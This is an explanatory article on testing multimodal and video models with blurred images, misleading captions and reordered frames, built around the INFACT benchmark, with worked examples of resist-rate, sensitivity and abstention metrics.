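# Testing multimodal models with degraded images, corrupted evidence and reordered frames

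## What a perturbation test adds to a clean score

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input, and a video model takes a sequence of frames sampled from a video. Researchers mostly measure both with question-answering benchmarks, in which the model receives a picture or clip with a multiple-choice question and its score is the share of questions it answers correctly. A perturbation test asks the same questions again after a specified change to the input. The tester might blur the picture, add a false subtitle or play the frames backwards, and then compare each new answer with the model's answer on the original input.

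Perturbation testing comes from image classification, where its best-known benchmark dates from 2019. In *INFACT*, Yang, Min and colleagues (2026) combined degraded pictures, misleading evidence and reordered frames in one protocol for video models and used it to test 14 models.

### From video file to answer

Before a video model processes a clip, software selects a limited number of frames, usually at even intervals. A vision encoder, which is a neural network trained on images, turns each frame into a grid of feature vectors, one for each small patch. A much smaller network, called the projector or merger, converts those vectors into visual tokens, which have the format that the language model uses for words. The language model takes the visual tokens and the question's tokens as one sequence and generates its answer token by token.

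Parikh, Fein-Ashley and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models*, write this as a product of probabilities. With Z for the visual tokens, Q for the question and a₁ to a_T for the tokens of the answer A,

$$p(A \mid Z, Q) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(a_t \mid a_{<t}, Z, Q).$$

The formula conditions the answer on both the visual input Z and the question Q, but nothing in it makes the answer depend on Z. If the question gives the answer away, the model can assign the right option a high probability from Q alone. The usual training objective scores only the output text, so it shapes visual processing indirectly at best.

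Qwen3-VL, an open model family that includes two of INFACT's 14 models, illustrates how much larger the visual input can be than the question. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the model's merger compresses each 2×2 block of features into one visual token, and a written timestamp such as "3.0 seconds" precedes each group of frames. *Penguin-VL* (2026) describes a similar layout, with timestamped frames first and the text after them. In the configuration that *From Overhead to Memory* (2026) reports, Qwen3-VL takes two frames per second, up to a limit of 768, and packs every two frames into at most 196 visual tokens. A clip at that limit can take up about 75,000 tokens, while the question takes perhaps a few dozen.

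Yang and colleagues used far fewer frames, with 16 evenly spaced across each video. In a three-minute clip, that leaves about 11 seconds between frames, long enough for someone to open a door, walk through and shut it. To check this choice, they tried between 2 and 32 frames per video on 500 of their videos, and found that 16 already captured most of the gain in accuracy on unaltered clips.

### Four routes to one right answer

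That accuracy on unaltered inputs is the clean accuracy. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, define it for N questions as

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{clean}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i],$$

where yᵢ is the correct option for question i, ŷᵢ is the option extracted from the model's output, and the bracket counts 1 when the two agree and 0 otherwise. With four options per question, blind guessing scores about 25%.

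A model might be shown a clip of someone opening a door and asked whether the person opens or closes it. It can reach "opens" by comparing frames in order and seeing the door go from shut to ajar to wide open. It can also infer the answer from the question's wording, if the question is "What does the visitor do to the door before stepping inside?", or from a subtitle that reads "she opens the door". Even a single frame of a woman on a doorstep with a key in her hand could be enough, since people in that position are usually about to open something. The answer gets the same score in every case, although only comparing the frames involves following the event.

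To check whether a model can answer from the wording alone, researchers run a text-only baseline, in which they withhold the video and supply only the question and its options. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Watch Before You Answer*, did this with seven proprietary models on three video benchmarks. On Video-MME, a widely used four-option benchmark, GPT-5 answered 48.2% of questions correctly without the video and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 58.2%. They conclude that text alone suffices for 40–60% of the questions in such benchmarks. That range somewhat overstates the share of questions that models can answer from the text, because it includes lucky guesses. If a model knows some answers and guesses evenly among four options on the rest, the two Video-MME scores correspond to knowing about 31% and 44% of the answers. Both figures are still large. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 53.3%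 without the video, so some of the progress on a video leaderboard can come from models getting better at guessing without watching.

The shortcuts are often mundane. Zhang and colleagues quote a question about how a cookie changes after someone decorates it (it becomes more colorful) and another about where a person is pouring cooking oil, with the floor and the sink among the wrong options.

A model's score without the image also depends on the prompt. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) withheld the images or video from four frontier models on six benchmarks without telling the models, which kept on average 70–80% of their normal accuracy. When they told the models that the image was missing and asked for a guess, accuracy fell markedly. A low text-only score may therefore be due as much to the wording of the prompt as to questions that can't be answered without the image.

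How well models can answer without the video varies by benchmark and question type. *DementiaCare-Bench* (2026), a video benchmark on dementia care, reports that Qwen3-VL-32B answered every clinical safety question correctly without seeing a frame, but scored 50%, exactly chance, on whether the caregiver in the clip had responded appropriately. On *SIV-Bench* (2025), which covers social interaction and offers five options per question, five models stayed close to the 20% chance level without the video. Good question design can evidently prevent models from answering from the wording alone.

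It does not close off the other routes. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Index*, audited 115 video benchmarks for shortcuts of several kinds, on samples of up to about 300 questions each. The audit included the three benchmarks from which Yang and colleagues drew many of their questions, and the scores of Qwen3-VL-8B on them look quite different from one another:

| Benchmark | No video | One frame | 32 frames |
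|---|---|---|---|
| MVBench | 31% | 48% | 66% |
| Video-MME | 40% | 42% | 66% |
| TOMATO | 23% | 22% | 31% |

On MVBench, a single frame provides about half of the gain that the full video gives over text alone. On Video-MME, a single frame adds almost nothing to the text, and the model needs more of the clip. On TOMATO, the model can't do well from the text alone or from a single frame, but it also gains little from the full set of frames. The margin of error at this sample size is around five points, so the small differences are not meaningful.

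Song and colleagues replaced the video with one-sentence captions of 32 frames, which a separate model wrote without knowing the question. On 23 of 78 benchmarks, a model given only these captions came within five points of a reference model that had the frames. This shows that text can contain the answer, but not whether a model given both the frames and a caption relies on the caption.

### Answers that should stay and answers that should move

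The same gap affects every test that removes the video. A model that can answer a question without the video may still use it when it is available. A perturbation test keeps the video and changes one thing about it.

Three such alterations of the door clip show what this adds. Motion blur, a form of visual degradation, smears every frame, but the door still visibly opens. Adding a subtitle that reads "closing the door" to the same footage is evidence corruption, an example from Yang and colleagues. Playing the frames in reverse is a temporal intervention, so the clip now shows the door closing.

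Blur and the false subtitle are label-preserving perturbations because they don't change the correct answer, or label, so a reliable model should keep its answer. Reversal is label-changing because it makes the original answer wrong, so a reliable model should drop it. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026), a study of AI legal reasoning, formalizes this distinction. Given an original input x and a perturbation τ, a model f should satisfy f(τ(x)) = f(x) when the change is irrelevant to the answer, and f(τ(x)) = y_τ when it is material, where y_τ is the new correct answer. INFACT's temporal test is more lenient, since it requires only that the model abandon the old answer.

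Neither kind of test is very informative alone. A model that ignored the video would pass every label-preserving test because its answers would never change, and a model that switched answers at any disturbance would pass every label-changing test. Recent work on vision-language models therefore uses both. *It's the Decoding Format, Not the Perturbation* (2026) combines crops, masked backgrounds and small brightness changes with a control that deletes the region containing the evidence. *Hidden Forgetting in Continual Multimodal Learning* (2026) compares how a model reacts to removed evidence with how it reacts to mild noise and rephrased questions.

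There is also evidence that stability under small changes can conflict with sensitivity to meaningful ones. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied image classifiers trained to be provably stable under small changes to the picture. They constructed changes within that protected range that altered what the picture showed, according to human labelers, but not the classifier's prediction. Defenses that increased stability made this failure worse. This is a good reason not to equate stability with understanding, though the result concerns adversarial changes to still images and does not establish that video models face the same trade-off.

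The pairing has an older source in software engineering. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) explains that in metamorphic testing, the tester checks whether two outputs are correctly related and need not judge either one by itself. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) adapted ideas from software testing for language models in a tool called CheckList, arguing that accuracy on held-out data often overestimates a model's performance. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes two of CheckList's test types. In an invariance test the prediction should stay the same, and in a directional expectation test it should change in a specified way.

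### From image classifiers to models that also read

ImageNet-C is the template for tests that use pictures. To create it, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, altered the validation images of ImageNet, a large object-recognition dataset. They applied 15 corruptions from four families (noise, blur, weather and digital artifacts), each at five levels of severity, which makes 75 altered versions of the set. The benchmark was designed to measure average performance under everyday damage, whereas adversarial testing looks for the worst case, a distortion computed to fool one particular classifier.

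Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divided each classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, an early network, before averaging. On this scale AlexNet scores 100 and ResNet-50, a later and better network, scores 76.7. But ResNet-50 also made far fewer errors on clean images (23.9% against 43.5%), and they found negligible progress in how much performance each network lost relative to its own clean performance. ResNet-50's lower error on corrupted images therefore came mainly from its better accuracy on images in general.

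A companion dataset, ImageNet-P, comes closer to the item-by-item comparison that INFACT uses. It contains short sequences in which one image changes very slightly from frame to frame. The score measures how often the classifier's prediction changes within a sequence, regardless of the correct label.

Unlike an image classifier, a vision-language model also receives a question, so if it still answers correctly when the image is corrupted, it may have coped with the damage or it may never have needed the image. Saxena and colleagues, who extended the ImageNet-C approach to 49 types of alteration and 11 vision-language models, therefore also tested every model without the image. They call the difference between clean accuracy and this no-image score the visual gain.

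The visual gain, or how much accuracy the images add, varies widely by benchmark. For Qwen3-VL-4B, it is 48.2 points out of a clean accuracy of 88.4% on MMBench, whose questions mostly depend on perception. On MMMU-Pro, which relies on expert knowledge and reasoning, it is 7.1 points out of 31.5%. A corruption that completely hid every image in MMMU-Pro would lower this model's accuracy by only about seven points, and anyone who looked only at the drop might call the model robust.

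### How INFACT works

INFACT contains 9,800 questions, each with its own video. Yang and colleagues divide them into two types, each with 12 categories. Faithfulness questions test agreement with the video, such as how many cubs the lioness has, which way a wheel turns, or what happened after the person sat on the sofa. Factuality questions test agreement with world knowledge, such as the city where the clip was probably filmed, or whether the steps for replacing a laptop screen appear in a logical order. The two types overlap because most factuality questions need the video too. To answer the laptop question, for example, a model must know how a screen comes off and see the order in which the person in the clip did the steps.

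Most faithfulness questions come from MVBench, Video-MME and TOMATO. For the factuality half, the team used existing collections on geography and culture, and instructional videos whose steps they shuffled to create incorrect procedures. They also used text-to-video models such as Sora and Veo 3 to generate clips in which objects defy gravity or break other physical laws.

A group of language models then filtered out ambiguous questions and those that a model could answer without the video, and human reviewers checked the rest. The filter seems to have removed the questions that models could answer from the wording. Text-only accuracy across the 14 models is between 26% and 31%, far below what Zhang and colleagues measured on Video-MME. Chance accuracy differs from 25% on some questions, since the procedural questions offer two options and some counting questions offer six, but no model does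 well on text alone. This kind of filter does not remove questions that a model can answer from a single frame.

Every question keeps its wording across four modes:

| Mode | Change to the video | Original answer | A reliable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Base | None | Correct | Gives it |
| II. Visual Degradation | Gaussian noise, motion blur or heavy compression | Still correct | Keeps it |
| III. Evidence Corruption | Injected captions, garbled subtitles or adversarial noise | Still correct | Keeps it |
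| IV. Temporal Intervention | Shuffled or reversed frames | No longer valid | Drops it |

Adversarial noise, a pattern of pixel changes computed to mislead vision encoders, is classed as evidence corruption because it is meant to deceive, even though it alters the picture. Mode IV applies only to a subset of questions whose answers depend on the order of events. The entries in the "Original answer" column may not hold for every question, so they need to be tested. Yang and colleagues had human annotators check the operators in Modes II and III.

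Twelve of the 14 models are open, with 7 to 34 billion parameters. The other two, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, are proprietary and no longer current. By October 2026, Song and colleagues were testing GPT-6 Astra and using Gemini 3.5 Flash as their reference. All 14 models answered with default prompts and no training on the task.

Yang and colleagues count a question about an altered clip towards a model's reliability scores only if the model answered the same question correctly in Base mode. This prevents a question that was too hard from the start from being counted as a failure under blur. However, it also means that the 14 models are scored on somewhat different sets of questions, and a stronger model's set probably includes harder ones.

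## Does the right answer survive the perturbation?

Suppose a model answers "opens" for the clean clip of the door and "closes" once the tester has blurred it. Counting the switch as a failure assumes that a careful viewer could still see the door opening. If the blur hides the door completely, the model's second answer is only a guess. If a perturbation changes what the footage shows, scoring against the original answer can reward a model for repeating that answer and penalize it for correctly reporting the new scene.

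A resist rate is the share of a model's correct answers on clean inputs that stay correct after a label-preserving change. For this rate to be meaningful, each altered input must still contain enough information to determine an answer, a property called answerability, and that answer must be the original one. Testers can check both conditions by showing the altered items to people who don't know the official answers.

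### INFACT's audit

Yang and colleagues did this with 200 randomly chosen altered question-video pairs for each operator in Modes II and III. Three annotators, who had not seen the official answers, judged whether each question was still answerable and, if so, picked an option. The majority view counted. In the results below, "answer kept" is the share of answerable questions on which the majority chose the official answer.

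| Operator | Answerable | Answer kept |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Motion blur | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| Compression | 99.5% | 100.0% |
| Garbled subtitles | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Adversarial noise | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| Injected captions, irrelevant | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Injected captions, misleading | 94.0% | 94.5% |

The assumption that the right answer survives looks safe for noise, blur and compression at the strengths Yang and colleagues used. Even a perfect result on 200 items is compatible with a true failure rate of about 1.5%, but the models' resist rates differ by far more than that.

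Misleading captions are less clear-cut. Multiplying the two figures gives about 89%, so on roughly one item in nine the annotators either saw no answer or chose a different one. How much this affects the models' scores depends on how common such captions are. Yang and colleagues used four irrelevant sentences for every misleading statement, but didn't specify whether one video can contain both. The problem affects about 2% of the caption items if each video has only one kind, but could affect up to 11% if most videos contain a misleading statement.

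The disagreements are also hard to interpret. Under a false caption the footage still shows the door opening, so the correct answer has not changed. Annotators who chose "closes" may have believed the caption, which is the mistake the operator is meant to provoke in models. In that case, the 94.5% measures how well people resist misleading text. It is a useful comparison for the models, but little evidence that the label is still valid.

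The remaining figures are surprisingly high. For every operator except misleading captions, the majority answer of three annotators matched the official answer on at least 99.5% of the answerable items. INFACT includes questions about which of four American cities appears in a clip and in which years archaeologists discovered a site, and three people without the official answers would normally miss some of these even on clean video. Perhaps the annotators looked facts up, or the random sample contained few such questions. Yang and colleagues don't explain the high agreement, and their audit doesn't include clean clips for comparison.

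From the description, the annotators also appear to have judged whole videos, whereas each model received 16 frames. Someone watching a blurred clip at full speed can follow a smeared shape as it moves. The audit is therefore stronger evidence that the answer is still in the altered clip than that it is in the 16 frames the model received.

### Human accuracy under heavier damage

Human annotators did much worse in a study by Latif and colleagues, *Enhancing Vision Language Corruption Robustness using Cross-Distribution & Prompted Denoisers* (2026), answering roughly 80% of the items correctly. The study corrupted the image and the question together, using 18 kinds of corruption for each. For example, a question about where two blue Lego figures are might be full of misspellings, or have digits in place of letters, and appear next to a distorted photograph. Latif and colleagues conclude that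 the dataset is still largely answerable, and that models should be expected to lose accuracy too.

The reported drop of about 20 points is accurate only if the same people would have scored close to 100% on the clean items. That isn't obvious, since the questions come from DARE, a dataset with a category of trick questions.

The two human results are closer than they look. INFACT's figures are majority votes and its second column leaves out unanswerable items, while Latif and colleagues report average accuracy. If three annotators are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896). The rest of the difference probably comes from the damage itself, because INFACT applies one operator at a time and never changes the question.

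A human baseline also changes how to interpret a model's score. If people score 80% on the corrupted items and a model scores 60%, the model is about 20 points below what a viewer can get from the input, and the remaining 20 points may be unattainable for anyone.

### Flips and inverted colors

Some perturbations change the correct answers to certain questions. Turning a picture upside down puts a lamp that was above the table below it. Mirroring swaps left and right, and inverting the colors, as in a photographic negative, turns a red car cyan. Converting the picture to grayscale removes the answer to a question about the car's color rather than changing it.

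Saxena and colleagues included all four changes in VLM-RobustBench and scored them as ordinary corruptions. They apparently did not remove questions about color or position. They computed every metric on the same 869 questions from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro. They left the question text unchanged and marked a response correct if its letter matched the original answer, so a model that chose "cyan" based on the inverted picture would have been marked wrong.

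This complicates one of Saxena and colleagues' main findings, that vertical flips and color inversion each lower the models' MMBench scores by about ten points, more than most of the severe corruptions do. They attribute the drops to strong priors about orientation and a dependence on absolute color. But ten points is about 90 of the 869 questions. If a few dozen of those 90 concern color or vertical position, a good part of the loss comes from models answering correctly for the altered picture.

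Among the published question categories, image style and attribute comparison have the largest average losses, and both could well include questions whose answers change under inversion. However, these averages cover all the corruptions together, so they don't show how much flips and inversion contribute. The objection hardly affects the results for noise or JPEG compression, which leave colors and positions mostly unchanged.

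Testers could read through the 869 questions fairly quickly and drop the affected ones or, better, correct their answers. If the answer key for a mirrored picture changes "left" to "right", the item tests whether the model follows the change. INFACT's reordered frames raise the opposite problem, because the original answer may still be right.

### When the evidence no longer suffices

If a perturbation removes the evidence, a reliable model should answer that it can't tell. Most multiple-choice tests have no way to record this. Latif and colleagues offered four options and asked for only the letter. Saxena and colleagues also asked for only a letter in their standard prompt, and the sample questions that Yang and colleagues print have no "cannot tell" option. A model without the evidence has to guess, and with four options it will pick the original answer about a quarter of the time. The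 tester then counts the lucky guesses as robustness and the unlucky ones as fragility, although the model lacked the evidence in both cases.

Some benchmarks test for abstention. *Dr. No* (2026), a study of steering vision-language models towards abstaining, describes two. UNK-VQA makes questions unanswerable by swapping a noun, changing an attribute or mismatching the question and the scene, and includes an explicit "Unanswerable" option. MM-UPD pairs solvable questions with unsolvable ones, in which the right option is missing, the options don't fit the question, or the question doesn't fit the image. Both create a mismatch between the question, the options and the image, so they don't test what a model does when the image becomes hard to read.

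*Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez, 2026) builds abstention into a perturbation test. The benchmark, OMD-Bench, covers 27 subjects, such as a barking dog, thunder or someone playing the guitar. Each subject appears in three channels: a video, a sound recording and a written description. People could identify the subject from any single channel about 93–95% of the time. The team then replaced channels with material about other subjects in all eight possible combinations, from none replaced to all three. Applying these combinations to 255 questions, each with one real and one mostly AI-generated version of the material, gives 4,080 items.

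To answer, a model must recognize the subject and know a fact about it, such as how many strings a guitar has. The five options are the right answer, three answers that would be right for other subjects, and one for abstaining. Two annotators determined the correct response to each item, and a third resolved disagreements. An answer key gave them the matching option, so the annotators only had to recognize what each channel showed and didn't need to know the facts. In INFACT's audit, it is unclear how annotators could have known them.

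The table shows the share of items in the AI-generated version on which people and the ten models abstained. The results for the real material are similar.

| Channels replaced | People | Models, average | Models, range | Models, average with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 4.1% | 0.4–8.2% | 3.1% |
| One | 0.0% | 10.0% | 2.5–18.2% | 6.3% |
| Two | 1.2% | 24.0% | 5.0–43.8% | 19.0% |
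| Three | 97.6% | 52.0% | 14.9–81.4% | 44.5% |

The models abstained too often when only one channel was reliable and too rarely when none was. They also stayed confident when all three channels were wrong. Gemini 2.5's average probability for its chosen answer fell only from 99.7% on intact input to 96.9%. Al Nazi and colleagues report that step-by-step reasoning brought eight of the ten models closer to human abstention rates overall. But on average it made models abstain less at every level, which helps when one channel is reliable and hurts when none is. The ten models, which include GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5, are no longer current.

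The evidence that models abstain too little is stronger than the evidence that they abstain too much. With two channels replaced, the video might show a dog while the recording is of thunder and the text describes a guitar. Nothing in the input identifies the dog as the original subject. People could almost always answer anyway, presumably because the options included the answer for the dog but not those for thunder or the guitar. When Al Nazi and colleagues removed the options for two of the models, accuracy with two replaced channels fell from about 66% to about 6%. They interpret this drop as a measure of how much the options help a model, but without the options the question has no determinate answer, so a model would have been right to decline.

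SciFigBench, a benchmark of charts from scientific papers, avoids this ambiguity by hiding a single label and asking an open question about it. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark by having GPT-4o propose labels to blur and human reviewers confirm or replace each choice. In 228 cases the reader cannot recover the label from the rest of the chart, for instance because it is the name of a dataset. In another 215 the reader can infer it, for instance because the axis also gives the value. A model therefore does badly on the first set if it always answers and on the second if it always abstains.

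The question did not mention any alteration. GPT-4o then judged whether each response flagged something as unreadable, whether it gave a specific answer and whether that answer was correct. On the unrecoverable labels, Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged the problem in 71% of cases, and none of the other seven models exceeded 19%. GPT-5.2, which wrote the best descriptions of the intact charts, flagged it in 8% of cases and gave a specific answer in 96% (a response can do both). When the hidden label was "Academic Funding", it answered "Customer Support", which was not a category in the chart.

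The models' guesses also provide a check on the reviewers' judgments. When models gave a specific answer, it was correct 14–66% of the time for the inferable labels, depending on the model, and 5–14% of the time for the unrecoverable ones. So most of the labels the reviewers considered unrecoverable were, though a few must have been guessable.

The form of the question also matters. GPT-5.2 acknowledged the unreadable label 23% of the time when describing the whole chart, but 8% of the time when asked about that label. Gemini 3.1 Pro acknowledged it more often when asked about it directly, and most of the other models rarely did in either case. For some models, a direct question seems to encourage a definite answer even without a list of options.

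Adding a "cannot tell" option to INFACT would probably not be enough either, because models that are confident in their wrong answers might seldom choose it. In a side experiment, Yang and colleagues asked eight open models how confident they were about 369 factuality questions on clean clips. The models reported at least 70% confidence in 90% of the 888 wrong answers that the team could analyze.

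### Before or after sampling and resizing

A perturbation can also fail to reach the model in the form the annotators saw. The tester can apply the damage before or after the model's software selects and resizes frames.

Frame sampling matters most for changes that affect only part of a clip. Yang and colleagues placed injected captions on randomly chosen segments of the video. If sampled frames are 11 seconds apart, as in a three-minute clip, a caption shown for five seconds would appear in a sampled frame less than half the time. When it doesn't, the model receives no caption, so an unchanged answer isn't evidence of robustness. The garbled subtitles are also out of step with the video by 0.5 to 2 seconds, which might irritate a viewer but is hardly detectable from frames that far apart.

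When frames are reordered, it matters whether the tester samples before or after shuffling. If the tester samples 16 frames and then shuffles them, the model sees the same pictures in a new order. If the tester shuffles the whole video first, the model gets 16 frames from random moments, so both the content and the order change, and either might explain a different answer. Reversal has much less of this problem, because evenly spaced frames fall at nearly the same moments in both directions.

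Resizing an image changes the strength of the damage. Saxena and colleagues specify Gaussian blur in pixels, with a radius of 0.5 at low severity and 2.5 at high severity. If a model's software then shrinks a large photograph to a quarter of its width and height, the strong blur has a radius of about 0.6 pixels in the image the encoder receives, close to the low setting. Averaging each 4×4 block of pixels also divides the standard deviation of independent noise by four, so high-severity noise falls from 0.10 to 0.025, close to the low setting of 0.02. Two models that resize differently can therefore receive quite different amounts of damage from the same file.

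Testers can reasonably damage either the original file or the resized frames. Damaging the file first is closer to real use, where a poor camera or a video platform does the damage and the model's own resizing may help to repair it. Damaging the resized frames is better for comparing encoders, because each one receives a comparable amount of damage. Compression should come before resizing because it works on the whole video. Yang and colleagues re-encoded the files at about 15% of their original bitrate.

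VLM-RobustBench shows why testers should spell out these steps. Its most damaging operator is upsampling, which enlarges the picture by a factor of up to six and lowers models' MMBench scores by up to 34 points. Saxena and colleagues attribute the drop to interpolation artifacts, since enlargement alone removes no information. Yet shrinking pictures to 15% of their size, which does destroy detail, lowers scores by only about five to ten points. One possible explanation is that the code crops the enlarged picture back to its original size, which would remove most of the scene and make many questions unanswerable. The listed settings give only the scale factor, so they neither confirm nor rule this out.

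### Removing questions that need no video

The choice of questions affects the scores as much as the choice of damage, because damage to the picture can't dislodge an answer that came from the wording. Let s be the share of a model's correct clean answers that come from the text alone, and r the resist rate on the rest. If the damage never affects the text-based answers, the overall resist rate is

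$$R = s + (1 - s)\,r.$$

With s = 0.4 and r = 0.6, the benchmark score is 76%, although the model keeps only 60% of the answers for which it used the video. A model that is better at guessing from the text has a larger s and looks more robust, even if its vision is no better. In a test with reversed frames, the questions it answers from the text instead make it look insensitive to frame order, because those answers never depended on the order.

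INFACT's filter against such questions left text-only accuracy close to chance. The filter therefore makes the benchmark harder and also removes most of s from the formula, so INFACT's resist rates are better evidence about vision than the same calculation on an unfiltered benchmark would be.

Questions that a language model can answer without the video are often those where the video shows what one would expect. Filtering out these questions leaves a larger share of clips that are unusual or hard to predict, so the scores may understate how well a model copes with blur in everyday footage, where its guesses are usually right. The filter also depends on which language models its builders used. Newer models may be able to guess answers that those models could not, so testers need to repeat the text-only baseline for each new model.

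## Scoring stability and sensitivity

Researchers score a model's answers on clean and altered inputs in several ways, and the choice of score can change which model looks reliable. Five common scores can be computed from the invented results below, which cover eight questions about short clips. The answers to questions 1 to 5 depend on the order of events, so the tester also reversed those clips.

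| Question | Clean | Blurred | No video | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Right | Right | Original answer |
| 2 | Right | Right | Wrong | Different answer |
| 3 | Right | Right | Wrong | Original answer |
| 4 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Original answer |
| 5 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Not counted |
| 6 | Right | Right | Right | – |
| 7 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | – |
| 8 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | – |

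Saxena and colleagues compare accuracies. They subtract accuracy on the altered input from clean accuracy to get the accuracy drop Δ, and divide the drop by the visual gain (VG) to get the relative corruption error (RCE):

$$\Delta = \mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{clean}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{pert}}, \qquad \mathrm{VG} = \mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{clean}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\varnothing}, \qquad \mathrm{RCE} = \frac{\Delta}{\mathrm{VG}} \times 100\%.$$

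Here Acc_∅ is accuracy without the image or video. The model in the table answers six questions correctly on clean clips (75%), five on blurred clips (62.5%) and two without the video (25%). The drop from blur is 12.5 points and the visual gain is 50 points, so the relative corruption error is 25%, meaning that blur removed a quarter of the accuracy the video had added.

Yang and colleagues follow each question individually. Let ŷᵢ be the model's clean answer to question i, ŷ′ᵢ its answer after the perturbation, yᵢ the original correct answer and S the set of order-dependent questions. The resist rate R and the temporal sensitivity score T are

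$$R = \frac{\#\{i : \hat{y}_i = y_i \text{ and } \hat{y}'_i = y_i\}}{\#\{i : \hat{y}_i = y_i\}}, \qquad T = \frac{\#\{i \in S : \hat{y}_i = y_i \text{ and } \hat{y}'_i \neq y_i\}}{\#\{i \in S : \hat{y}_i = y_i\}}.$$

Under blur, the model kept four of its six correct answers, a resist rate of 67%. When the frames were reversed, it changed one of its four correct answers to order-dependent questions, a temporal sensitivity score (T) of 25%. T is one minus the resist rate for the order-dependent questions, but it is reported as a sensitivity score because the tester hopes the model will change those answers when the frames are reversed, whereas under blur the tester hopes it will keep them.

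### Answers lost and answers gained

The model lost two correct answers to blur (questions 4 and 7) but also gained one (question 8). If L is the share of all questions that go from right to wrong and G the share that go from wrong to right, then

$$\Delta = L - G, \qquad R = 1 - \frac{L}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{clean}}}.$$

Gains offset losses in the accuracy drop but don't affect the resist rate. Two models with the same drop can therefore have very different resist rates.

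One example comes from Bench-C, a benchmark of still images that Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) built in *Benchmarking Corruption Robustness of LVLMs* by applying 19 types of corruption at five severities to the images of 849 multiple-choice questions. The mildest spatter raised Eagle-X5's accuracy by 0.4 points, and the mildest elastic warping raised Falcon2-VLM's by the same amount. Eagle-X5 gained 14 correct answers and lost 11, while Falcon2-VLM gained 69 and lost 66. Their resist rates work out at about 97% and 82%, respectively.

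Readers also need to check which answers a published "flip rate" counts and what total it divides them by. For Qwen3-VL-8B on heavily enlarged pictures, Saxena and colleagues report 36.3% in one table and 32.4% in another. Both figures count answers that went from right to wrong. The difference would mostly disappear if 36.3% is a share of the questions the model answered correctly on clean images and 32.4% is a share of all questions. Other researchers count every changed answer, including changes from one wrong option to another.

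### Why stability and sensitivity belong together

A program that always chose option A would have a resist rate of 1 and a temporal sensitivity score of 0. With four options, a program that chose at random each time would have a resist rate of about 0.25 and a sensitivity score of about 0.75, which is higher than the score of any of INFACT's 14 models. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest sensitivity scores among them, with 0.54 on faithfulness questions and 0.72 on factuality questions.

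Averaging the scores doesn't solve the problem. Yang and colleagues compute an overall reliability score as the mean of the resist rate under visual degradation, the resist rate under evidence corruption and the temporal sensitivity score. The program that always chose A would get (1 + 1 + 0)/3 ≈ 0.67. None of the 12 open models reaches that in either half of the benchmark; the best scores are 0.64 and 0.63.

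A fairer score would be R + T − 1, which would give both programs 0 and a perfect model 1. On the faithfulness questions, with the two resist rates averaged, Gemini 3 Flash would score about 0.45, GPT-5.1 about 0.19 and the best open model about 0.10. These figures are rough, since INFACT measures R on all questions and T only on the order-dependent ones, but they give a better idea of how far most of the models are from being both stable and sensitive.

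### How much guessing could explain

A resist rate of 0.80 could mean that the perturbation made the model fail on a fifth of the questions it could otherwise answer. It could also mean that the perturbation had no effect and some of the model's guesses changed when it was run again.

As an illustration, suppose that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among m options. If it knows a share k of the answers, its clean accuracy is a = k + (1 − k)/m, which gives

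$$k = \frac{a - 1/m}{1 - 1/m}.$$

Now suppose that a harmless perturbation leaves all its knowledge intact but makes it guess afresh. A guess is right both times with probability 1/m², so the resist rate is

$$R = \frac{k + (1-k)/m^2}{a}.$$

With a clean accuracy of a = 0.55 and m = 4 options, the model answers 40% of the questions correctly without guessing and another 15% by lucky guesses. Only a quarter of those lucky guesses are right again on the second guess, so R = 0.4375/0.55 ≈ 0.80. The table applies the formula to five models' clean accuracies on INFACT's faithfulness questions, assuming four options per question.

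| Model | Clean accuracy | R with fresh guesses and no harm | Measured R, visual degradation | Measured R, evidence corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA2-7B | 43.4% | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 55.7% | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60.2% | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.1 | 68.7% | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.4% | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

For four of the five models, a calculation that assumes the altered inputs do no harm gives resist rates within about three points of the measured ones. In this calculation, the resist rate also rises with clean accuracy, so a higher resist rate alone doesn't show that a better model is more robust. The number of answer options also has a large effect. On INFACT's procedural questions, which have two options, a model with 55% clean accuracy would have a resist rate of only 0.59 under the same assumption.

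But models don't seem to guess afresh every time. As a control, Yang and colleagues also shuffled or reversed clips for questions whose answers don't depend on order. Seven open models lost only 4.5–9% of their correct answers. Fresh guessing would produce losses that small only if the models' clean accuracy on these questions were about 74–85%, and on faithfulness questions overall it was 53–61%. The control figures may come from a separate sample, though, because the sensitivity given for comparison for Tarsier-34B on order-dependent questions is 21.5%, higher than its score in either half of the main results (18.3% and 0%).

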